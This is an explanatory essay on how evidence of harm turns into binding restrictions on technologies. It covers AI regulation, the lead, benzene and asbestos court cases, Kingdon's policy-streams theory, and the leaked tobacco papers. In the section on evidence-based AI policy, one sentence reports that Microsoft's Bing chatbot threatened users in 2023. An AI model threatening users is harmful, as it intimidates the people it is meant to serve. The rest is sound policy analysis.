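# When published evidence of harm leads to binding restrictions on a technology

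## How a published finding becomes a binding rule

Published evidence of harm preceded two measures on AI in 2026, but only one is legally binding. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In September 2026 US President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on safety checks for advanced AI systems. The accord has no legal force, as Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

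Governments have responded to evidence of harm from technologies at very different speeds, and sometimes not at all. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states agreed on two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, and the treaty restricting them came in 1987. The international response to the Fukushima accident of 2011 was a non-binding action plan, even though the accident has the same top rating on the international severity scale as Chernobyl, so severity alone cannot explain the difference.

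### What counts as a binding restriction

A binding restriction is a rule backed by law that forbids, limits or sets conditions on making, selling or using a technology, with a penalty for breach. It can take any of these forms:

- **Ban.** The EU's rule on nudification tools keeps a whole type of product off the market.
- **Moratorium**, a ban for a limited time. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Germany ordered its oldest reactors shut for three months.
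- **Licence.** A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.
- **Limit on use.** Police in the EU may not use AI cameras to identify people in real time in public spaces, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack, as Malay Mail explained in *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025).
- **Duty to test, report or disclose.** Companies in the EU have had to label deepfakes since 2 August 2026, and to make their chatbots tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
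- **Recall or stop order**, for a product already in use. The US aviation regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after its second fatal crash.
- **Export control.** Since October 2022 US companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China.
- **Court order.** In June 2020 a US appeals court cancelled the federal registrations of three weedkillers based on the chemical dicamba, and with them the right to sell the products. (The regulator approved new registrations that October.)
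- **Treaty.** Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 states phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer. A treaty binds states, which usually have to pass laws of their own before it reaches a company.

These forms differ enormously in how much they burden the maker. A labelling requirement and a ban are both binding, but people who published evidence hoping for a ban may well see a label as a defeat.

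A voluntary commitment is a promise by companies or states that no court or regulator can enforce. The wording often makes this clear, as in the White House accord, where the signatories "believe" that each company "should" put controls in place. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* contrasts this wording with the agreements that CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, makes with companies. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

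Such a promise can still lead to a rule, because it gives legislators a text that companies have already accepted. The accord leaves open the possibility of writing its measures into law later. But a promise can just as easily give legislators a reason to wait. On the day of the signing, Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised never to stifle AI's growth, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

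Lawsuits for damages compensate people for harm already done, and a manufacturer can lose, pay and keep selling its product. But a lawsuit can force a company to disclose internal documents, and a settlement may include court-enforceable limits on its conduct. US states sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s to recover the cost of treating smokers. The 1998 settlement also required the companies to remove cigarette advertisements from billboards.

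### The steps from finding to rule

Before a finding leads to a rule that restricts anyone, it must be published and believed, and the harm must be attributed to the technology. The issue must then get onto the agenda, someone must propose a rule, someone with legal power must adopt it, and the rule must survive in court and be enforced. Evidence can fail at any of these steps.

Evidence of harm is not always published. The maker of a product usually has the best evidence about it, and confidentiality agreements bind many of the employees who have seen that evidence. Governments hide evidence too. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident two days after the explosion, and only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had measured abnormal radiation.

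The people with the power to restrict the technology must then believe the finding. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write in *Multiple streams analysis* that officials never have enough information to settle a question themselves, so they decide whom to trust. They may not believe sound evidence because they distrust whoever published it, or because the industry keeps casting doubt on it. The chemical industry lobbied successfully against limits on CFCs for about ten years after the 1974 warning.

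Attribution means showing that a particular technology caused a particular harm. A reader can accept every figure in a study of depressed teenagers and still deny that an app made them depressed. Attribution is especially difficult for general-purpose software, since a fraudster who wrote his letters with a chatbot could probably have written them without one.

A harm with a clear cause still has to get onto the agenda, the short list of problems that officials are working on. Most problems never do, and public interest does not guarantee it. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports a 2024 study by Schiff on whether social media attention to AI shapes the agenda of the US Congress. Discussion of AI's economic side did, but discussion of its ethics did not, even though legislators' own interest in the ethics debate was growing. Evidence can therefore be widely shared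 and still be framed in terms that legislators do not take up.

Somebody must also have a written proposal that states what is forbidden, to whom, and who will check. Without one, officials who want to act have nothing to adopt, and attention shifts elsewhere while the experts are still drafting. The proposal then goes to a legislature, minister or agency with the legal power to decide, which may refuse it. Where a majority is needed, political leaders assemble it with concessions and package deals, as Zohlnhöfer and Herweg describe in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, so the final rule may be much weaker than the finding seemed to call for.

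Companies then sue. The owner of the Biblis nuclear plant challenged Germany's 2011 shutdown order and won in 2013, partly because the authorities had not given the company a chance to respond before issuing it. Parliament had permanently closed the plant by then, so only money was at stake. Judges may also find the evidence too weak, and how much they require varies from law to law.

Enforcement is the last step, and it can fail even when the earlier steps have succeeded. On the day the nudification ban took effect, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still reachable (UA.News, *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico). A first-day count is weak evidence of how well the ban will work over a year. The delay in appointing regulators is more worrying. Fifteen months after the deadline,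 Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed theirs, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

### Kingdon's account: problems, proposals and politics

Real cases seldom follow that order. A proposal may exist for years before anyone publishes the evidence that gets it adopted. The best-known account of why this happens is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He studied the US federal government, drawing on 247 interviews he held between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

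Kingdon rejected the picture of government in which officials notice a problem, order a set of solutions and choose the best. He described three "streams" that run side by side, each at its own pace:

- In the **problem stream**, conditions compete for officials' attention. A sudden, visible harm (a focusing event) can push one of them forward. The push may not last unless the event confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds", in Kingdon's phrase.
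- In the **policy stream**, specialists work on proposals, slowly. They circulate papers, hold hearings and revise one another's drafts. The proposals that last tend to be technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable to the specialists themselves, to the public and to elected politicians.
- The **politics stream** consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from interest groups and shifts in the national mood.

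Large changes in policy become possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political support coincide. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. Most windows close before anyone has used them. The people who use them are called policy entrepreneurs. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define them as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in a change. They may be politicians, lobbyists or academics. Typically they have had their solution for years and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

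Attention moves quickly, but proposals take years to develop. Cairney and Zahariadis draw what they call a partly counter-intuitive conclusion, that attention to a problem may last only if officials know a solution already exists. On this view, a finding published before there is a workable proposal is likely to be forgotten, however good it is.

The nudification ban fits this account fairly well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a bill to amend the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026). The bill's main effect was to give industry more time to meet its duties. Members of the European Parliament then proposed adding the ban to the bill, in amendments listed in the Parliament's notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*. One of them, the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, thought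 the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through the platforms. He told Entrevue in *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he had decided to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it". The ban became law as part of the same bill that relaxed the AI Act's timetable. Cairney and Zahariadis describe attaching a favoured solution to a bill already in progress as a feature of US lawmaking, and it evidently works in the EU too.

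Later scholars have filled two gaps in Kingdon's account. His book was about how issues get onto the agenda, but many issues on the agenda never become law. In 2015, Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer therefore split the process into two couplings of the streams. The first produces a proposal, and the second, in which majorities and vetoes matter most, gets it adopted. On the second gap, Signé cites Thomas Birkland's 1998 finding that focusing events do not open windows by themselves. Much depends on whether the public already cares, whether organised groups are ready to act, and how clear the event's causes and harms are, which is again a matter of attribution.

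The main weakness of Kingdon's account is that it explains past windows better than it predicts new ones. Once a law exists, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that preceded it. It is hard to tell in advance whether a window is open or how long it will stay open, and Cairney and Zahariadis call significant policy change "difficult to predict". Loose use of the terms makes this worse. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 stated in their abstracts that they applied it. They also quote an earlier review, which found that scholars in the field use the same terms but don't agree on their definitions.

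Zohlnhöfer and Herweg reply that the criticism is out of date, since researchers now have common hypotheses and agreed ways to measure the main concepts. The central hypothesis is that the agenda is more likely to change if a window opens, the streams are "ready for coupling" and an entrepreneur promotes the change. This is an improvement because studies can now produce evidence against the hypothesis. However, it is still only about likelihood, and readiness is much easier to recognise afterwards. Kingdon's account is safest as a list of things to look for in a case, including one where nothing happened, rather than as a way to estimate the odds of change in the next case.

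### Seven kinds of evidence

The kind of evidence also matters, because each kind tends to stall at a different step. Documents and testimony from insiders can show what a company knew and when, which outsiders can rarely establish, but a company's private worry doesn't prove that its product caused the harm. Journalists can connect a product to identifiable people, though they often rely on sources whom no court can question. Health studies and environmental measurements come closest to establishing cause, but they can take decades.

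An accident gets attention at once, but a single accident is a poor guide to how often accidents will happen. Records of misuse show that people are already doing harm with a product, but not how much of that harm they would have done without it. Tests can show what a system is able to do before anyone has been hurt, though not whether anybody will use it that way. Predictions can be made earliest, when there are no victims to cite as evidence.

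Four questions apply to each kind of evidence: what it can show, what it cannot, what an authority restricted as a result, and how long that took. A list of restrictions alone would make evidence look far more powerful than it is, because almost every restriction has some published evidence behind it. Correcting for that requires including cases in which good evidence led to nothing, or to a promise. The time a restriction took depends on which date is used as the endpoint. Officials signed the EU's amending regulation on 8 July 2026 and it entered into force on 27 July, but its ban on nudification tools did not apply until December.

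## How much proof the law demands

Evidence strong enough to restrict a technology under one law can be too weak under another. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before an authority may lawfully restrict a technology. The burden of proof determines whether those who want the restriction or those who want to sell the technology must supply that evidence. Legislators set both in statutes, often in a few vague words, and judges then decide what those words mean.

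### Lead in petrol: a risk of harm was enough

US refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to make engines run more efficiently, and in the mid-1970s about 90% of the country's petrol still contained it. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, or that cars produced most of the lead in the air. But it was impossible to tell where the lead in a person's blood had come from, because people also took in lead from food, and small children from flakes of old paint.

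The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the agency concluded that lead from cars posed a significant risk of harm, particularly to city children. It ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years.

Lead producers and refiners sued, and at first they won. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the EPA had to show that cars added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court reheard the case and upheld the limits by five votes to four. The statute and the evidence had not changed, but the new majority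 read the statute's phrase "will endanger" differently.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that a town can be endangered by a hurricane that never reaches it, so a law about danger lets an agency act before anyone is hurt. Danger depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so a small chance of a great harm may qualify, as may a greater chance of a lesser one. The Ethyl Corporation argued that the harm must at least be probable, but the majority refused to set any such threshold.

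The majority also refused to consider lead from cars in isolation. Suppose that air and food each add 30 micrograms of lead to every 100 grams of a person's blood. Neither source would be a hazard alone, but the total of 60 would be a definite threat to health. On the company's reading of the law, the EPA could never have restricted any source of lead except perhaps paint. The majority still required the agency to give rational grounds for its conclusions, and said the agency could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

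Congress had set a stricter standard elsewhere in the same Act. Before the EPA could list a pollutant for national air-quality limits, it had to find that the pollutant had an actual adverse effect on health. The court thought the stricter standard reasonable because a listing triggers a series of mandatory measures in every state.

### Benzene: the risk must be significant

In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene in workplace air, although everyone agreed that the chemical could kill. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, had cut the limit from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm in 1978.

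OSHA had little evidence that benzene caused harm at 10 ppm or below. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would be expected, but all three men had probably worked with other suspect chemicals. The agency relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. It assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that companies would have to invest about $266 million in equipment and that some 35,000 workers would be exposed to less benzene.

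In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA could lower an exposure limit only after finding that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. He reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk, since people accept some risk whenever they drive a car or breathe city air. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He left the agency to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

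Stevens added that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not". Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, so it lacked a majority, although people often cite it as the Court's rule.

The lead and benzene cases differ less than their outcomes suggest. Stevens accepted that OSHA could act on uncertain science and make cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them. But the EPA had found a significant risk from lead, whereas OSHA had made no such finding about benzene at 10 ppm. Stevens expressly left open whether the evidence could have supported one. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit's *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* described benzene's significant health risks as undisputed. OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, nine years after its first attempt, this time with a finding of significant risk.

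In other industries, the evidence did not meet the test. Every medical expert consulted about cottonseed mills agreed that the dust had some biological activity and recommended medical checks for the workers. The Labor Secretary nevertheless found too little evidence that workers faced a significant risk which lower exposure limits would substantially reduce, according to a Department of Justice filing.

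### Pfizer: precaution in the EU courts

EU law includes the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm can justify restriction before cause and effect are settled. The leading judgment on how much evidence this requires is Pfizer Animal Health v Council, from 2002. Farmers had been adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make livestock grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines ineffective. In December 1998 the EU's member governments withdrew the authorisations of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics.

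The governments did this against the advice of the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition, which had seen no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer sued and lost. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, held that an authority need not wait until science has fully shown that a risk is real or how large it is. But the authority must first have experts assess the risk, and its fear must be adequately supported by the available data rather than based on conjecture. It may reject its advisers' conclusion only if it gives reasons of the same scientific quality.

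This standard is lower than the one Stevens proposed, since a risk can have adequate support in the data and still be less likely than not. It also leaves the authority much freedom, because the court intervened only against manifest errors, and a government that may choose between scientific opinions can usually find one that supports what it wants to do. However, requiring an assessment rules out a ban based on public alarm alone.

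### Asbestos: 126 years from warning to ban

A restriction can fail in court even when hardly anyone doubts the harm, as happened with asbestos. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who had died of lung disease after years in an asbestos factory. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom. The committee did not add asbestos disease to the list of illnesses that entitled workers to compensation.

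In 1930 a British government study of 363 asbestos workers found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them, and rules on factory dust followed the next year. The link to cancer took longer to establish because the cancers appear decades after exposure. The epidemiologist Richard Doll showed in 1955 that long-serving workers at one English factory had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, including in people who had only lived near the mines.

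The EPA began work on an asbestos ban in 1979 and issued it in 1989 under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The ban would have ended almost all use of asbestos in the United States by 1997. The agency estimated that it would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives counted for less than present ones, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

In 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban in Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer, but the statute allowed the EPA to act only against an "unreasonable" risk, and only with the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The agency had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly examined intermediate measures, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. It had done too little to find out whether substitutes were safer.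 Some were suspected carcinogens, and brakes without asbestos might have caused more road deaths. The agency had also denied companies the chance to cross-examine its witnesses on some of its exposure estimates.

The court also gave heavy weight to costs. The whole rule would cost between $2 million and $5 million per life saved, but the court examined it product by product. Banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years. The judges said more people would die from swallowing toothpicks in that time.

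The court's point about substitutes is hard to fault, since a ban that moves people to a more dangerous product does harm. The "least burdensome" test is harder to defend, because the EPA had already spent ten years on its case and the court now expected it to analyse the alternatives to a ban for each product, starting with the mildest. The ruling left in place only the bans on new uses of asbestos and on a few products that companies had already stopped making. For the next 25 years, the agency did not complete a ban under that section on any other chemical already in use.

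Congress changed the statute in 2016 and removed the words "least burdensome." The EPA now decides first whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, without considering cost. If the chemical does, the agency must restrict it enough to remove that risk, and considers cost only when choosing how. In March 2024 the agency used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that US companies still imported. Some chlorine manufacturers have up to 12 years to comply.

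The evidence that chrysotile causes cancer was broadly the same in 1991 and 2024, and the EU had banned it from 2005. In the United States, the main change was in the legal test. The 2024 rule may not last. Industry groups challenged it as too strict, and a victims' organisation as too lenient, in the Fifth Circuit, the court that struck down the first ban. In June 2025 the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule. It dropped that plan the following month, so the rule stayed in force and the lawsuit went ahead.

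### The cost of each mistake

Someone deciding whether to restrict a technology can mistakenly restrict a safe one or fail to restrict a harmful one. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany describes this dilemma as one of timing, since legislators who act too early may discourage discovery and those who wait may find the harm well under way. Requiring stronger proof of harm makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, so the best standard depends on how much damage each mistake would do.

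Suppose a new food additive has a 30% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, leaving it on sale will cost society $9 million a year. If it is safe, banning it will cost $1 million a year in lost benefits. The expected cost of leaving it on sale is $2.7 million a year (30% of $9 million). The expected cost of a ban is only $700,000 a year (70% of $1 million), so the ban is the better choice even though the additive is probably safe.

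The two choices have the same expected loss when the probability of harm equals the loss from a mistaken ban divided by the combined loss from both mistakes. Here that is 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. If the two losses were swapped, a ban would be worthwhile only above 90%. "More likely than not" is the right standard only if the two losses are equal. The majority in the lead case reasoned the same way, writing that the risk needed to justify regulation falls as the harm gets worse.

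An authority can often wait for better evidence. Suppose that a free one-year study would settle whether the additive is harmful:

| Choice | Cost if harmful (30% likely) | Cost if safe (70% likely) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on sale for ten years | $90 million | 0 | $27 million |
| Ban for ten years | 0 | $10 million | $7 million |
| Leave on sale during the study, then follow its result | $9 million | 0 | $2.7 million |
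| Ban during the study, then follow its result | 0 | $1 million | $0.7 million |

Both plans that include the study are better than deciding now, and a temporary ban during the study is best. But this depends on the authority following the study's result. If a temporary ban tends to become permanent, its expected cost rises to $7 million, and leaving the additive on sale during the study would be better. If the additive cannot be withdrawn once people rely on it, leaving it on sale costs $27 million. Much of the disagreement about new technologies is about whether banning them or allowing them is harder to reverse.

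Nobody can calculate the 30% in this example for a truly new technology, and people who disagree about a ban will usually disagree about that number too. The losses also fall on different people, so a lower total does not compensate a company whose product is banned or a family whose child dies.

### How common are false alarms?

If authorities often restricted safe products, that would be a reason for a stricter standard of proof. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for such cases in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature, much of it by critics of the precautionary principle. They counted an allegation as correct only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed that the action was unnecessary.

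Most of the 88 cases failed this test. In some, the risk turned out to be real, and in others, scientists had not settled the question. In the rest, no government had regulated anything, or the dispute was about swapping one risk for another. Hansen and Tickner were left with four false alarms: the US swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

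Saccharin is the clearest example of a product that regulators wrongly suspected. It caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban it. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Later research showed that the cancers arose through a process that does not occur in people, and the label requirement ended in 2000. In the swine flu case, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disease. Two of the four cases, swine flu and the maize disease, were not restrictions on a technology.

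The four mistakes found among the 88 cases do not show that only 5% of restrictions are mistaken, because the 88 were all cases that somebody had complained about. Nobody knows how many mistaken restrictions drew no complaint. The study also puts unresolved cases in a separate category. A critic can fairly object that this counts every doubtful restriction as something other than an error, even though people who could not use the product lost its benefits.

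A mistaken ban is also harder to discover than a mistaken approval. If a harmful product is on sale, doctors can eventually count the patients it has harmed. When a government bans a safe product, people stop using it and companies have little reason to pay for more studies, so evidence of its safety may never appear. So although the review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, it is much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare.

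### The argument over evidence and AI

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable AI models, and wrote that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress from the state had urged him to veto it, partly because there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks, because the evidence about AI is biased. Developers choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study the effects that are easy to measure, and much of their funding comes from the companies that regulation would affect. A record of safe use can also mislead,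 as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes that the first rules should produce evidence. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. The paper accepts that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule such as a ban, but argues that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. It lists 15 measures, including registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States and the United Kingdom one each.

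The argument that ignorance justifies finding out more is convincing. In the table above, a cheap study was worth more than any decision made without it. The claim about bias is only partly right. Companies do have reasons to hide harm, as the tobacco industry did, but other pressures lead people to exaggerate it. Alarming results attract press coverage and research funding, and a developer may benefit from a reputation for building something dangerously powerful. Biased evidence is a reason for independent checks, but not for assuming that the harm is greater or smaller than reported.

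Casper and colleagues also call the risk that a registration rule will unnecessarily burden some companies "practically negligible". That is plausible for registering a model, but less so for an independent assessment that delays every release. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. Smaller companies have not, so the burden depends largely on which developers the rules cover.

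The "evidence-based" position that Casper and colleagues criticise is more moderate than its label suggests. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote in 2024 that "highly committal" AI policy should require strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues object that the group's proposals were too vague to act on, and that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it. A mistaken rule does more harm if it is expensive and hard to reverse, so such rules should need more evidence than others.

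By July 2025 Bommasani's group had become more specific, asking governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm after release, protect independent researchers from lawsuits and require large developers to disclose their safety practices. Both camps therefore favour rules that produce evidence. The group also proposed agreeing in advance which evidence should lead to which response, so that people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on what to do in each case.

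They still disagree about how to judge the evidence once it arrives. Bommasani's group wants policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. This sensibly avoids blaming AI for crimes that would have happened anyway. But an agency that had to measure the added risk precisely would have to isolate one source when only the total can be observed, which is what the lead producers wanted to require of the EPA. The group has not said how large or how certain the marginal risk must be before a government should act.

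Others doubt that governments should write special rules for AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that societies first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then legislate, as they did with the printing press, comic books and video games. In his view, legislators cannot foresee how a technology will develop, so they commit to answers before the questions are clear. He also argues that large companies, which are better organised than the public, shape the rules to suit themselves, and that the rules become so hard to amend that they outlive their purpose. He cites a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the major platforms, withdrew from the state.

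A legislator who can't foresee how a technology will develop can't foresee that it will be harmless either, and a list of false alarms leaves out lead and asbestos. Regulatory capture is a real danger, and the Mississippi example shows that it can happen without conspiracy, because a large company can afford compliance costs that drive a small one away. But organised industries also use their influence to prevent rules, as they did when they went to court to have the restrictions on lead, benzene and asbestos struck down.

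The difficulty of amending rules is the strongest of these points, because a temporary restriction is worthwhile only if it ends. An essay in Lawfare that warns against hasty technology laws recommends limiting how long they last. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that favours restraint, proposes expiry dates and compulsory reviews for AI rules. It also stresses the value of waiting for information, but waiting helps only if somebody is collecting that information. AI developers hold much of it, so this argument for restraint also supports the disclosure rules that Casper and colleagues want.

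Dickinson would rely on general law instead, such as the law of fraud and the right to sue for injury, which already applies to AI. The history of asbestos gives this idea some support. US consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 50,000 in 1991, the year the court struck down the ban. Lawsuits by injured workers had made the material ruinously expensive to sell, though workplace limits and bad publicity also contributed to the decline. But no worker won a major victory against the manufacturers until 1973, which was 75 years after Deane's report. Because the diseases take decades to appear, many of those whose claims drove asbestos off the market had inhaled the dust long before anyone could sue.

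## Internal documents and testimony from insiders

In 1977 lawyers for injured asbestos workers obtained a file of old letters from Raybestos-Manhattan, an American maker of brake linings. Its president had written in 1935 to a lawyer at another asbestos company that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Manufacturers had been telling juries that nobody could have known the danger to insulation workers before the 1960s. The letters made that defence hard to believe, though they contained no new medical evidence, and more juries ordered the companies to pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

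Outsiders can count the people who fall ill, but it usually takes an insider, meaning a present or former employee or contractor, to show what an organisation knew and what it chose to do. What a company knew matters in law because one that unknowingly sold a harmful product may owe compensation, while one that knew of the harm and denied it may have committed fraud. It also matters in politics, because legislators who relied on a company's assurances have a reason to act when they learn that those assurances were false.

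### Documents, facts and beliefs

Documents are usually the strongest evidence an insider can provide. A court can establish who wrote a memo and when, and the author seldom wrote it with a lawsuit in mind. US courts generally let a company's opponents use its internal statements against it. But people can misread an authentic document. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a slide about collecting data "directly from the servers" of Google, Facebook and other companies. The companies denied giving the agency that kind of access, and The Washington Post revised its report.

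An insider can also testify about facts, such as what happened at a meeting. Others who were there can confirm or contradict the account, and lawyers can cross-examine the witness. Because this evidence depends on one person's honesty, opponents have a reason to attack that person. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, testified in 1995 about how the company had handled research on the dangers of smoking. The company's investigators compiled a dossier of about 500 pages on him. Wall Street Journal reporters checked the main accusations and found many of them unsupported.

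Testimony about beliefs is harder to use. An insider who says her colleagues expect a disaster gives evidence of what they expect. Informed people's expectations deserve some weight, but a court cannot authenticate a forecast, and an agency that must establish that a risk is significant would still need to know the reasons behind the forecast.

### Tobacco: the manufacture of doubt

In 1950, studies from the United States and Britain linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the largest US cigarette companies met in New York in December 1953 to agree on a response. The next month they placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund research into smoking and health.

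Tobacco companies paid for research into other possible causes of cancer, publicised scientists who disagreed with the majority, and called for more studies. This strategy did not require them to prove that cigarettes were safe. An internal Brown & Williamson proposal of 1969 stated that "Doubt is our product" and called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The strategy works particularly well where the law demands strong proof of harm, because an industry then avoids restrictions for as long as experts appear to disagree.

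Doubt delayed regulation but did not stop all of it. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health doctor, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress required warning labels the next year and banned cigarette commercials on television and radio starting in 1971. Neither measure required a leak. But smokers sued the cigarette companies for about 40 years without collecting any damages, partly because jurors thought smokers had chosen the risk.

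Merrell Williams, a paralegal in Louisville, Kentucky, secretly copied about 4,000 pages of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson's papers while working for a law firm that was sorting them in preparation for lawsuits. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The following month The New York Times began reporting on the Brown & Williamson papers, which included a 1963 memo in which the company's chief lawyer wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." An anonymous sender also mailed a set of the papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Brown & Williamson went to court to get the papers back and lost, and the university put them online in July 1995.

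Mississippi sued the tobacco industry in May 1994, and most other states followed. The lawsuits gave the states power to demand more documents, and Minnesota's alone produced tens of millions of pages. In 1996 a Florida jury that had seen some of the Brown & Williamson papers awarded a smoker $750,000. In November 1998 four companies settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using cartoons in advertising, close the industry bodies that had spread doubt, and publish their documents. The settlement binds the companies that signed it, although Congress never voted on it.

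The documents nearly brought federal regulation as well. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes, citing the companies' papers as evidence that they intended nicotine to act as a drug. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000 by five votes to four. The majority accepted that smoking was a grave danger to health, but held that Congress had not given the agency this power. Congress granted it in June 2009 through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which lets the FDA regulate the ingredients and marketing of cigarettes but forbids the agency to ban them altogether. The act came 59 years after the first strong health studies and 15 years after the leak.

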